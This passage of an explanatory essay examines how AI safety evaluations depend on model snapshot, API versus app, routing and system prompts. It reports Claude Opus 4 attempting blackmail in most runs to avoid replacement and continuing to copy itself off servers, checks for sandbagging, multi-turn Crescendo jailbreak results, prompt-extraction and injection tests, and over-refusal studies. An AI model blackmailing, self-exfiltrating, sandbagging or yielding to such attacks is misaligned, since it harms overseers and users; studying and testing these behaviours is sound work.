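Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It had run similar scenarios with an automated auditing tool, and believed from these that the released model behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". That is plausible for the part of Apollo's result that came from the model obeying bad system prompts, but Anthropic said this fault explained the findings "largely but not entirely".

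The released model also kept some troubling behavior. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. When it believed it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic trained against this second behavior only very late, and wrote that it was "still largely present in the final model".

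Anthropic and Apollo knew before release that Apollo had tested an early snapshot, and readers learned this from the card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also attributed Apollo's finding to "an early version of Opus 4", and Fortune (2025) used similar words. But Axios reported the finding directly after the blackmail result, so a reader could easily take both as evidence about the same model. Anthropic reported results from the deployed model unless it specified otherwise, so the blackmail rate describes the released Claude Opus 4, while Apollo's advice was about the early snapshot.

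Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests avoided the main weakness of the o1 card. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, including the final release candidates and versions trained only to be helpful, without safety training. Some snapshots did better on biological and chemical threats, others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic reported the scores achieved by any snapshot to its chief executive and board, so a weak early snapshot could not make a model look safe if a stronger one scored higher. But the published card mostly gives scores for the final model, so readers may see lower numbers than the decision-makers did, and cannot tell how much lower.

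### Changes after release

A system card can go out of date even if it describes exactly the version released on launch day. OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT in August 2025, and on 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the two versions, which it labels gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3.

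| Share of answers that are not unsafe | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

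On the mental health test, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 73% to about 7%. An outside tester who ran those prompts in September and published the results in November would have correctly reported the failure rate of the version they tested, but that rate would have been about ten times the current one.

The first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI wrote both tests and ran them on the August version after it had launched, so nobody had these scores at launch. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model will score poorly on prompts chosen partly because it failed them, and a new version would probably gain some ground even if it were no better overall. OpenAI estimated that the update cut responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, while the two new tests imply reductions of about 90% and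 95%. On the self-harm tests, which already existed, unsafe answers fell by a little under half, which is still a large change for an update that kept the name GPT-5.

After the update, the extremism score fell slightly, and accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions fell from 0.46 to 0.44. Scores on four groups of jailbreak prompts rose by between 0.014 and 0.031. The largest gains came in the areas that OpenAI had set out to fix. Similarly, training Claude Opus 4 not to obey harmful system prompts nearly eliminated that behavior. Whether two checkpoints are "nearly identical" depends on what the developer trained for between them and whether the test measures it.

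### Version labels in 2026

Anthropic's cards from 2026 list the model versions used in particular tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one such test from February, a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms so that testers underestimate it. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests on four versions: two partially trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. An AI grader scored the transcripts, a researcher read the suspicious ones, and Anthropic reported no explicit sandbagging. Pooling the versions does little harm when the count is zero, but if Anthropic had found 20 cases, readers would need to know how many came from the final model.

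Anthropic also compared the versions with each other, checking tests on which scores had dropped sharply from earlier checkpoints to later ones. A model that could solve a problem halfway through training but later fails at it may have lost the ability, begun to refuse, or begun to hide what it can do.

For the July 2026 Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version to measure what the model could do in online influence campaigns, and the fully trained version to see what users would get. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run such a campaign unaided, and the fully trained version continued to refuse.

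Anthropic's June 2026 card covers two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On attacks against models that operate software, Anthropic gives the result for Mythos 5 and applies it "by extension" to Fable 5. That inference is sound if the two models share weights, but weaker if they had separate safety training. In a card published three months later, Anthropic credits Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together with the strongest hacking abilities of any model it has released, but names only Mythos 5.1 when it claims a lead over Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in the card. Readers who use Fable therefore have to check which model each result is for.

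The June card also describes a change that a checkpoint's name would not have revealed. Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai. It put off correcting the problem in training until future models.

OpenAI's caveat for GPT-6 Astra was closer to the one it had given for o1. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's published scores are "the maximum at any effort", or the best result at any reasoning setting, and may differ slightly from those of the models in ChatGPT. Separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the metrics they are responsible for and send them to a central team for publication.

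## The API and the consumer product

Two testers can use the same checkpoint and still measure different configurations if one sends requests through the API and the other types them into the app. OpenAI raised this objection in October 2025, after a campaign group reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o. Several teams have since run the same tests through both the API and the app. The results usually differ, but the app is not always safer.

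### What the developer adds to the app

The developer supplies the system prompt, filters and tools in its own app. App builders who use the model through the API and want similar protection usually have to add it themselves. OpenAI, for example, offers its moderation filter as a separate API service, so a test that calls only the model runs without it.

Outsiders rarely know everything an app contains. Of the four companies whose chatbots Steel and colleagues tested, only Anthropic discloses that it runs its published classifiers on its own product. Google and Meta have released safety classifiers for others to use, but neither discloses whether Gemini or Meta AI uses them.

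Developers need user accounts to apply age rules. None of the four companies verifies age at sign-up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as usage patterns, time of day and account age. It applies stricter settings if the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, and adults can lift them with a selfie or an identity document. Meta makes similar estimates, Google filters content on parent-supervised child accounts, and Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults. The settings for minors don't apply to testers using the API, and they apply to testers using the app only if the developer treats the test account as a minor's.

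The app also stores past conversations and may draw on them in later replies, whereas an API request includes no earlier conversation unless the app builder adds it. Steel and colleagues could not turn this memory off in every app, and they ran some of their attacks from the same account. They searched the transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but memory could still have affected the answers.

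### Routing and fallback

Developers also choose which model answers in the app. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #61*). The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the conversation needs tools, and whether the user explicitly asks it to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version answers instead (called fallback). App builders bypass the router by naming a model in each API request.

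Routing can serve safety as well as speed and cost. By October 2025, OpenAI was passing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to its reasoning models. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that outsiders could not run automated tests of this router at scale. Some safety routing does affect API users. Steel and colleagues describe a classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 API that passes flagged requests to a safer model.

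In 2026 the free ChatGPT account that Steel and colleagues used received GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%. Some conversations opened on the flagship and dropped to the smaller model partway through. Their free Gemini account alternated between Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%) and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (40%). A safety figure for such an app is therefore an average over models:

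app's rate = sum over models of (share of conversations that the model handles × that model's rate inside the app)

Treating each conversation as having one model is a simplification. The share of conversations each model handles can vary with the user's subscription, the day's usage and the subject of the conversation. A tester with a paid account can often select a model and hold it fixed, but the result does not describe what free users get.

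### Why outsiders test the API

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes the choice auditors have to make between questioning the real chatbot by hand and questioning a copy by program. Using a program is faster, probably cheaper and allows far more prompts, but the copy may behave differently from the original. Harvey and colleagues consider Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, a good candidate for copying because its underlying model is public and a tester might be able to extract its system prompt. A copy of ChatGPT would also need OpenAI's router and filters, which outsiders do not have.

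The API makes testing cheap. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API fees for their whole audit, including the grading, which took about 26,000 requests. API users can also send each request without conversation history, set the temperature on many models, and often choose a dated version of the model, so another team can repeat the test.

Testing the apps takes much more work than testing the API. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to question ChatGPT and Gemini through an automated browser, but the sites rejected the messages, so the team entered 200 prompts by hand. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT one turn at a time. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) automated the process but sent at most 150 prompts every three hours and stopped for two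 hours whenever they hit a usage limit. They warn that the companies' terms of service may restrict this kind of automation.

Researchers therefore rely heavily on the API even when they want to know about chatbots. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers tested mainly through the API.

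### The GPT-5 dispute of October 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, published *The Illusion of AI Safety* in October 2025. Its researchers had sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of two models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports the results:

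| Result on 120 prompts per model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 52 (43%) | 63 (53%) |
| Answers that encouraged the user to continue the conversation | 9% | 99% |

For example, Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that when the researchers asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to someone's parents, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote it. When they asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help and GPT-5 listed six.

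The Center blamed "safe completion", the approach that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5. The model tries to give the most helpful answer that stays within policy instead of refusing a risky request outright. The Center found that GPT-5 often placed warnings beside the dangerous details, and it called these warnings a "token gesture". The count of such answers depends on the grader, who has to decide whether a warning changes the category. The gap of 11 answers could also be partly due to chance.

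The 99% figure probably measures something other than harmful answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's later report, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, reprints an answer that describes a dangerously restrictive diet, warns the user not to follow it and then offers to write a five-day weight-loss plan. If the researchers counted offers like that as encouragement, the 99% reflects GPT-5's habit of ending its answers with an offer. That habit can do harm in a conversation about eating disorders. But a line in ChatGPT's system prompt could plausibly strengthen or suppress it, so the choice between the API and ChatGPT may affect this figure more than it affects the count of harmful answers.

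In a statement to *The Guardian*, quoted by Landymore, OpenAI objected that the study did "not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". It listed parental controls, automatic routing to safer models, and an updated GPT-5 model that was better at recognizing distress. It also said that the Center had accessed GPT-5 through the API rather than through ChatGPT, which has more safeguards.

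This reply combines an objection about timing with one about the route. The first has some support. On OpenAI's own tests, the 3 October version gave fewer unsafe answers about self-harm than the August version, though OpenAI did not publish those scores until 27 October. The scores do not show that the Center was wrong about the GPT-5 that people had been using since August.

The objection to testing through the API instead of ChatGPT is harder to assess. OpenAI gave no rate for ChatGPT in the statement that Landymore quotes. Neither Quinn nor Landymore reports which GPT-5 model the Center requested. The API offered several, including the reasoning model and a version that OpenAI provided for reproducing ChatGPT's fast model. A tester who requested "gpt-5" would have received the reasoning model, which handled only some of ChatGPT's conversations.

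Even if OpenAI was right that the Center tested both models through the API, the missing safeguards cannot by themselves explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, because both models would have lacked ChatGPT's protections. The ranking would change in the app only if those protections helped GPT-5 more than GPT-4o. That is possible, since OpenAI had built its new routing around the GPT-5 models, but its statement gives no evidence of it.

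The Center's public claim was also broader than an API test could support. MLex's summary *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (14 October 2025) describes GPT-5 as producing more harmful responses "when integrated into ChatGPT". If the Center used the API, it had measured what app builders receive. OpenAI's reply is reassuring for users of those apps only if the builders added their own safeguards. Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, accused OpenAI of trading safety for engagement, but neither Quinn nor Landymore quotes him on the choice between the API and ChatGPT.

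Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now relax the restrictions in most cases.

### Tests of both routes from the same month

Two teams happened to test GPT-5 through both routes in October 2025. Neither used the Center's prompts, but both covered sensitive subjects.

Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and route. Another AI model played a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or psychosis. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for protective behavior, such as suggesting outside help. For the API conversations, the team used the model versions OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT's behavior, so any gap between the API and ChatGPT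 should have been small.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. This fits OpenAI's claim that the app is safer. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, and ChatGPT showed somewhat more harmful behavior and less protective behavior than the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. The Center ranked the two models in the opposite order, but it scored answers to 120 prompts, while Kirgis and colleagues scored long conversations with a persistent user.

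Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with those of SpiralBench, the public benchmark they had taken their scenarios from. Its creator had tested the same GPT-5 API version in mid-August and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the test is less likely to explain the reversal. An August result from this version would have been badly out of date by the time of the Center's report, even for someone who used only the API.

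The samples are small. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns (a correlation of 0.41), but switching between them or to an AI grader did not change the main results.

Lipphardt and colleagues collected their answers in a single week of the same month and published the study in conference proceedings, whereas most comparisons of the two routes are preprints. They put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT (GPT-5) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) through both the web and the API and checked whether each answer was "moderated", meaning the model had withheld or softened something. GPT-4o, the grader, classed 18% of each chatbot's web answers as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API answers and 9% of Gemini's.

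ChatGPT's web answers were thus more cautious, in line with OpenAI's reply, but the difference was five statements in 100, and it depends on the grader. A classifier that the team had trained to detect censored answers found a gap in the same direction but put the rates several times higher, at 82% on the web and 58% through the API for both chatbots combined. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku graded ChatGPT's answers, it agreed with the human annotators on moderation only 14% of the time.

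More moderation is not always safer either. Refusing some of the statements, such as a request for help killing a country's leader, protects people. But the statements also included a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square, and refusing to answer it withholds historical information. Lipphardt and colleagues, who were studying access to information, regard the stricter web answers as a problem.

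### The same attacks on both routes

Steel and colleagues ran the most direct test of harmful requests through both routes, in May and June 2026. They chose ten harmful goals from the categories in a Canadian online safety bill, such as encouraging a teenager to starve or planning an attack on a public venue. An openly available model acted as the attacker. It began with a harmless question on a related subject and escalated over as many as 20 turns, a method known as Crescendo, while a second model graded each reply. The team tried each goal three times in English and three times in French, for 60 conversations per combination of product and route and 420 in all.

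| Product | Success rate through the API | Success rate in the app | Model tested through the API | Models that the app served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | None | Not identified |

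The 7% for Claude's app is calculated from the separate rates for English (10%) and French (3%), which together come to 4 successes in 60.

Only ChatGPT has a large gap, and the cause of the gap cannot be identified. The app might have been safer because of its system prompt or filters, or because GPT-5.3-mini responds differently to these attacks. A smaller model might refuse more often or write answers too vague to meet the grader's threshold, but it might also be easier to manipulate. Steel and colleagues sensibly chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities fall between those of the app's two models, but this choice does not separate the possible causes.

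GPT-5.3-mini's success rate through the API is missing. If it were 38%, the app's additional layers would have contributed almost nothing. If it were 62%, they would account for nearly the whole gap of 24 points, and if it were 80%, they would have a larger effect than the published figures suggest. Steel and colleagues did not see ChatGPT's app block any messages, so any protection outside the model worked silently.

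The gap also varied by subject. Requests for help making deepfake intimate images succeeded in all six attempts on both routes. Cyberbullying requests succeeded in six of six attempts through the API and four of six in the app. Most of the 14-success gap between ChatGPT's API and its app therefore came from requests about self-harm, hatred, violence or terrorism.

Gemini's rates of 62% and 67% suggest that Google's app adds little protection against these attacks, but they do not show that the app and the API behave alike. Steel and colleagues also tested an older Gemini version through the API, where the overall rate was 58%, close to the newer version's 62%. Yet successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 on the older version to 4 of 12 on the newer one, while successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Because the Gemini app was serving two models, the similar totals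 for the app and the API could hide differences just as large.

Claude offers the cleanest comparison because the API and the app both used Haiku 4.5. One attack succeeded through the API and four in the app, all four of them requests about deepfake intimate images. A difference of three could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that the app was safer. Some behavior that looks like a product feature also appeared through the API. Claude's app gave a crisis line or similar resource in 11 of 12 self-harm conversations, and the API version of Haiku did much the same.

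A strict filter helped keep Meta AI's attack success rate to 5%, but there are no API results to show how the model would do without it. The rate is low partly because the filter blocked many harmless opening messages, which ended some attacks before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

The attacking model wrote new messages each time, so the two routes were tested with the same goals and method but different wording. In 27% of the combinations of goal, language, product and route, repeated attempts produced both successes and failures. This happened in 50% of the combinations for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. Steel and colleagues treat the results for individual categories as rough indications and rely on the large contrasts, such as the one between Claude's API and Gemini's.

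### Gaps on tests without harmful requests

Wang and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly, though they did not test harmful requests. They sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the API and the chat site, seconds apart. They used paid accounts, selected the model on the chat site, turned off personalization and most tools, and graded both sets of answers the same way. Accuracy across nine benchmarks averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, and all seven systems scored lower on the chat site.

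The largest gap was on a sycophancy test that uses personal disputes posted on Reddit. Researchers show the model the same dispute from each side and count how often it tells both people they are in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the app than through the API, and Gemini 3 Flash, in its fast mode, did so 19 points more often.

The models' rankings also differed between the API and the app. On a test for social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the app. A buyer comparing the two on API scores would have picked the one that did worse in the app.

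Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average. Changing the temperature and related settings on two of the benchmarks had no significant effect on accuracy. The remaining difference must come from parts of the product that outsiders cannot set, from errors in the circulated prompts, or from a different checkpoint served under the same name, a possibility Wang and colleagues could not rule out.

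To study sycophancy, Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The web versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high on the web as through the API. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on a test that presented both sides of the same quarrel. It told both people they were right in 43% of cases on the web and 82.3% through the API.

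The direction of the gap between API and web scores also varied in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. Higher scores mean more endorsement. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same through both in November 2025 (74.8 and 71.7). In another round, its API score stayed at about 75, but its web score averaged 5.5.

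No single correction converts API results into app results. The developer's additions to a chatbot may make it more careful about explosives but, if they also make it warmer, more inclined to flatter. Whether API results overstate or understate the app's risks depends on the product, the date and the kind of harm.

### What developers' own figures describe

Developers can also test the model outside any live product. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI states that its results come from an offline setting unless it notes otherwise. In an offline evaluation, testers run prompts through the model directly and grade the answers. ChatGPT's router does not choose the model, there is no account history, and filters outside the model operate only if the testers switch them on.

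OpenAI's objection to the Center's study therefore applies to many of its own published figures. An offline refusal score also leaves out automatic routing and parental controls, so in that respect it is closer to an API result than to a measurement of ChatGPT. A developer can defend this choice because a model that is safe without those features gives every product built on it a safer starting point, and the score does not change whenever someone adjusts the app. But readers cannot rely on the offline score to know what a ChatGPT user will see.

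In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI adds tests on production-like conversations, which resemble what people send to the live product. Older tests often consist of single blunt requests that few users would write, and a longer conversation with a vague or gradually worsening request may expose failures that those requests would not. The new tests make the prompts more realistic but don't change the configuration. A production-like conversation replayed offline still goes to a model that OpenAI picked for the test, whereas the same conversation in ChatGPT might go to a reasoning model because it is sensitive, or to a mini model because the user has reached a limit.

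## System prompts

An app builder who uses a model through the API cannot change its weights but can write its system prompt. The model computes each word of its reply from all the preceding text, including the system prompt, so an instruction there to refuse dangerous requests makes refusals more likely. Removing the instruction returns the model to its earlier behavior, because the weights have not changed.

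Developers also use system prompts to change their own products quickly. In July 2025, xAI blamed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, for a series of antisemitic posts. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a line from the prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and noted that it was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Grok had also been giving its surname as Hitler, and xAI responded by adding an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity (Willison, 2025). A tester who logged only the model's name that month could have gotten different answers on different days without any change of checkpoint.

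### The order of authority

A conversation can contain conflicting instructions from the model's developer, the app builder and the user. OpenAI calls its own instructions the system message and the app builder's instructions the developer message. Unlike o1-preview, o1 let app builders attach a developer message to every request, and OpenAI worried that they might use it to get around the model's safety training. It therefore collected examples of conflicting messages and trained o1 to prioritize the system message, then the developer message, then the user's message.

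The o1 card includes several tests of this training. In one, OpenAI told the model to act as a math tutor and not give away the answer, and the user tried to trick it into revealing the answer. In others, OpenAI used the system message to forbid the model to say a certain phrase or reveal a password, then tried to extract it with a lower-ranked message.

| Share of tests in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking message | GPT-4o | o1 |
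|---|---|---|
| System message conflicts with developer message | 74% | 80% |
| Developer message conflicts with user message | 68% | 78% |
| Tutor, rule in the system message | 33% | 95% |
| Tutor, rule in the developer message | 58% | 92% |
| Forbidden phrase, attack in the user message | 74% | 91% |
| Forbidden phrase, attack in the developer message | 82% | 70% |
| Password, attack in the user message | 85% | 100% |
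| Password, attack in the developer message | 69% | 96% |

The tutor figures suggest that an app builder's rule holds almost as well as OpenAI's own. But in direct conflicts, o1 followed the wrong message about one time in five, and it was worse than GPT-4o at protecting a phrase from an app builder. OpenAI has since trained its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's message tries to override the instructions above it.

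xAI ranks messages in a similar way but always supplies the top layer itself. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company explains that it puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation, including those that arrive through the API. Anything an app builder writes goes after it, and the safety policy outranks the app builder's instructions, which outrank the user's. An outside tester who leaves the system prompt empty is therefore still testing this model with a safety prompt.

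### SPLX's test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

The day after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the security firm SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), a test of how much the system prompt mattered. SPLX reports running more than 1,000 attack scenarios against each of three configurations: one with no system prompt, one with a basic safety prompt, and one with a prompt strengthened by SPLX's own "hardening" software. It then ran the same tests on GPT-4o.

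| SPLX score (higher is better) | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no prompt | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5, hardened prompt | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, hardened prompt | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

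Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, while safety covers harmful content and misuse. The basic prompt raised the overall score by 46 points for GPT-5 and 52 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5 in all three configurations, and its lead ranged from 18 points with no prompt to 42 with the hardened one.

Some of the low scores without a system prompt are unsurprising. Business alignment partly measures whether the model refuses tasks outside its domain and avoids promoting competitors. Without a system prompt, the model has no assigned domain and no information about competitors, so scores near zero are little evidence of how good its safety training is.

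Other results are harder to explain. Adding the basic prompt cut GPT-4o's security score from about 82 to 52. Hardening slightly lowered GPT-5's overall score even though its security and business alignment scores rose, so the safety category must be weighted heavily. SPLX does not explain these drops or give the weights. It also claims hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 55.

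SPLX has a commercial interest in the result. It sells automated attack testing, prompt hardening and filters, and its page ends with an offer of a free scan. The hardened prompt came from one of its products, and SPLX does not say whether it developed that product using attacks like the ones in the test.

It is also unclear who wrote the basic prompt. SPLX describes it in its method section as a generic layer of safety instructions, but elsewhere on the page attributes it to OpenAI. The United Nations University's summary, *AI Social Engineering*, correctly gives the hardened scores as 55% for GPT-5 and 97% for GPT-4o, but calls the basic configuration "standard ChatGPT safety". If the prompt was generic, the scores with the basic prompt show how the models behave in an app whose developer wrote a few lines about safety, not in ChatGPT.

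In CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and was continually improving its safeguards. The spokesperson cited a different test from SPLX's and did not address SPLX's scores or the effect of the system prompt. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's technology chief, suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run a narrow set of tests that were "not industry relevant". Neither side ran the other's test in the same configuration, so the exchange could not settle whether GPT-5 was less safe or SPLX's attacks were harder.

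### Safer, or just readier to refuse?

SPLX did not report how often each prompt made the models refuse harmless requests, so its higher safety scores could reflect better recognition of harmful requests or simply more refusals.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, designed an experiment to separate response bias from discriminability. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit one, and an explicit one with a rule for uncertain cases. Each version had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested 13 models, keeping each model's requests fixed while they changed the prompt.

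They analyzed the refusals with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

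The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the second kind for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the experiment, going from the first kind of prompt to the second would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also made the models more likely to refuse but did not reliably increase d′. Whether a prompt put answering or refusing first had a small effect on d′, but d′ differed far more between models.

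The researchers counted only explicit refusals, so a model that answers a harmful request with safe advice counts as having missed it. This may understate the performance of newer models that developers train to respond that way. A small model graded the responses, and one human rater agreed with its final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105. To save money, the researchers gave the three most advanced models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 28 to 30 requests each. The main analysis compares system prompts with each other and leaves out the condition with no system prompt.

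Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a safety prompt in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split harmful requests into fragments, embedded most of them in long documents and asked the model to put the pieces together. They then added a system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. To measure wrongful refusals, they also gave each model 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three document lengths.

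| Model | Safe responses to attacks, no prompt | Safe responses to attacks, safety prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | Harmless questions refused, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.2 became much safer against these attacks but refused nearly six times as many harmless questions. GPT-4.1 became safer without refusing more of them, so a general increase in refusals does not explain its improvement. The prompt described the danger that the attack exploited, which may have helped the model recognize it. An app builder who did not expect this attack would probably have written a less useful prompt.

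The effect can also depend on the developer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 36 protein-design requests, repeating each request five times under each of several system prompts. A third of the requests involved ordinary human proteins with no biosecurity concern, and the rest involved proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the requests without a system prompt and 0.6% when the prompt described it only as a helpful biology assistant. When the prompt told it to decline anything that might help someone make a harmful biological agent, and to refuse when in doubt, it refused 156 of 180 times (86.7%). Only 24 responses were not refusals, so Nova Pro must have refused at least 36 of the 60 times it received a harmless request (60%).

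Refusal rates for Anthropic's Claude models changed little with the system prompt, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% of the requests under every prompt, including at least 83% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's API returned most of these refusals as blocked requests, which suggests a filter outside the model that the system prompt does not control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly refused more harmless requests when the prompt vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher (62%) than with the neutral prompt (42%).

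A similar trade-off appears in models that take spoken input. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), safety prompts generally increased wrongful refusals and helpfulness prompts tended to reduce them, although one model, MiMo-Audio, changed little with either prompt.

Meta ran into this trade-off with Llama 2, which it released with a default system prompt that stressed safety. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), attacks on the smallest chat version succeeded 92% of the time with no system prompt, 82% with a prompt about being helpful and 51% with Meta's original prompt, as graded by GPT-4. The last figure was 74% when Llama Guard did the grading. Meta later dropped the prompt because it caused too many refusals of harmless requests, so the 51% figure no longer applies to the model as most people would run it.

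### Developers' figures with and without a prompt

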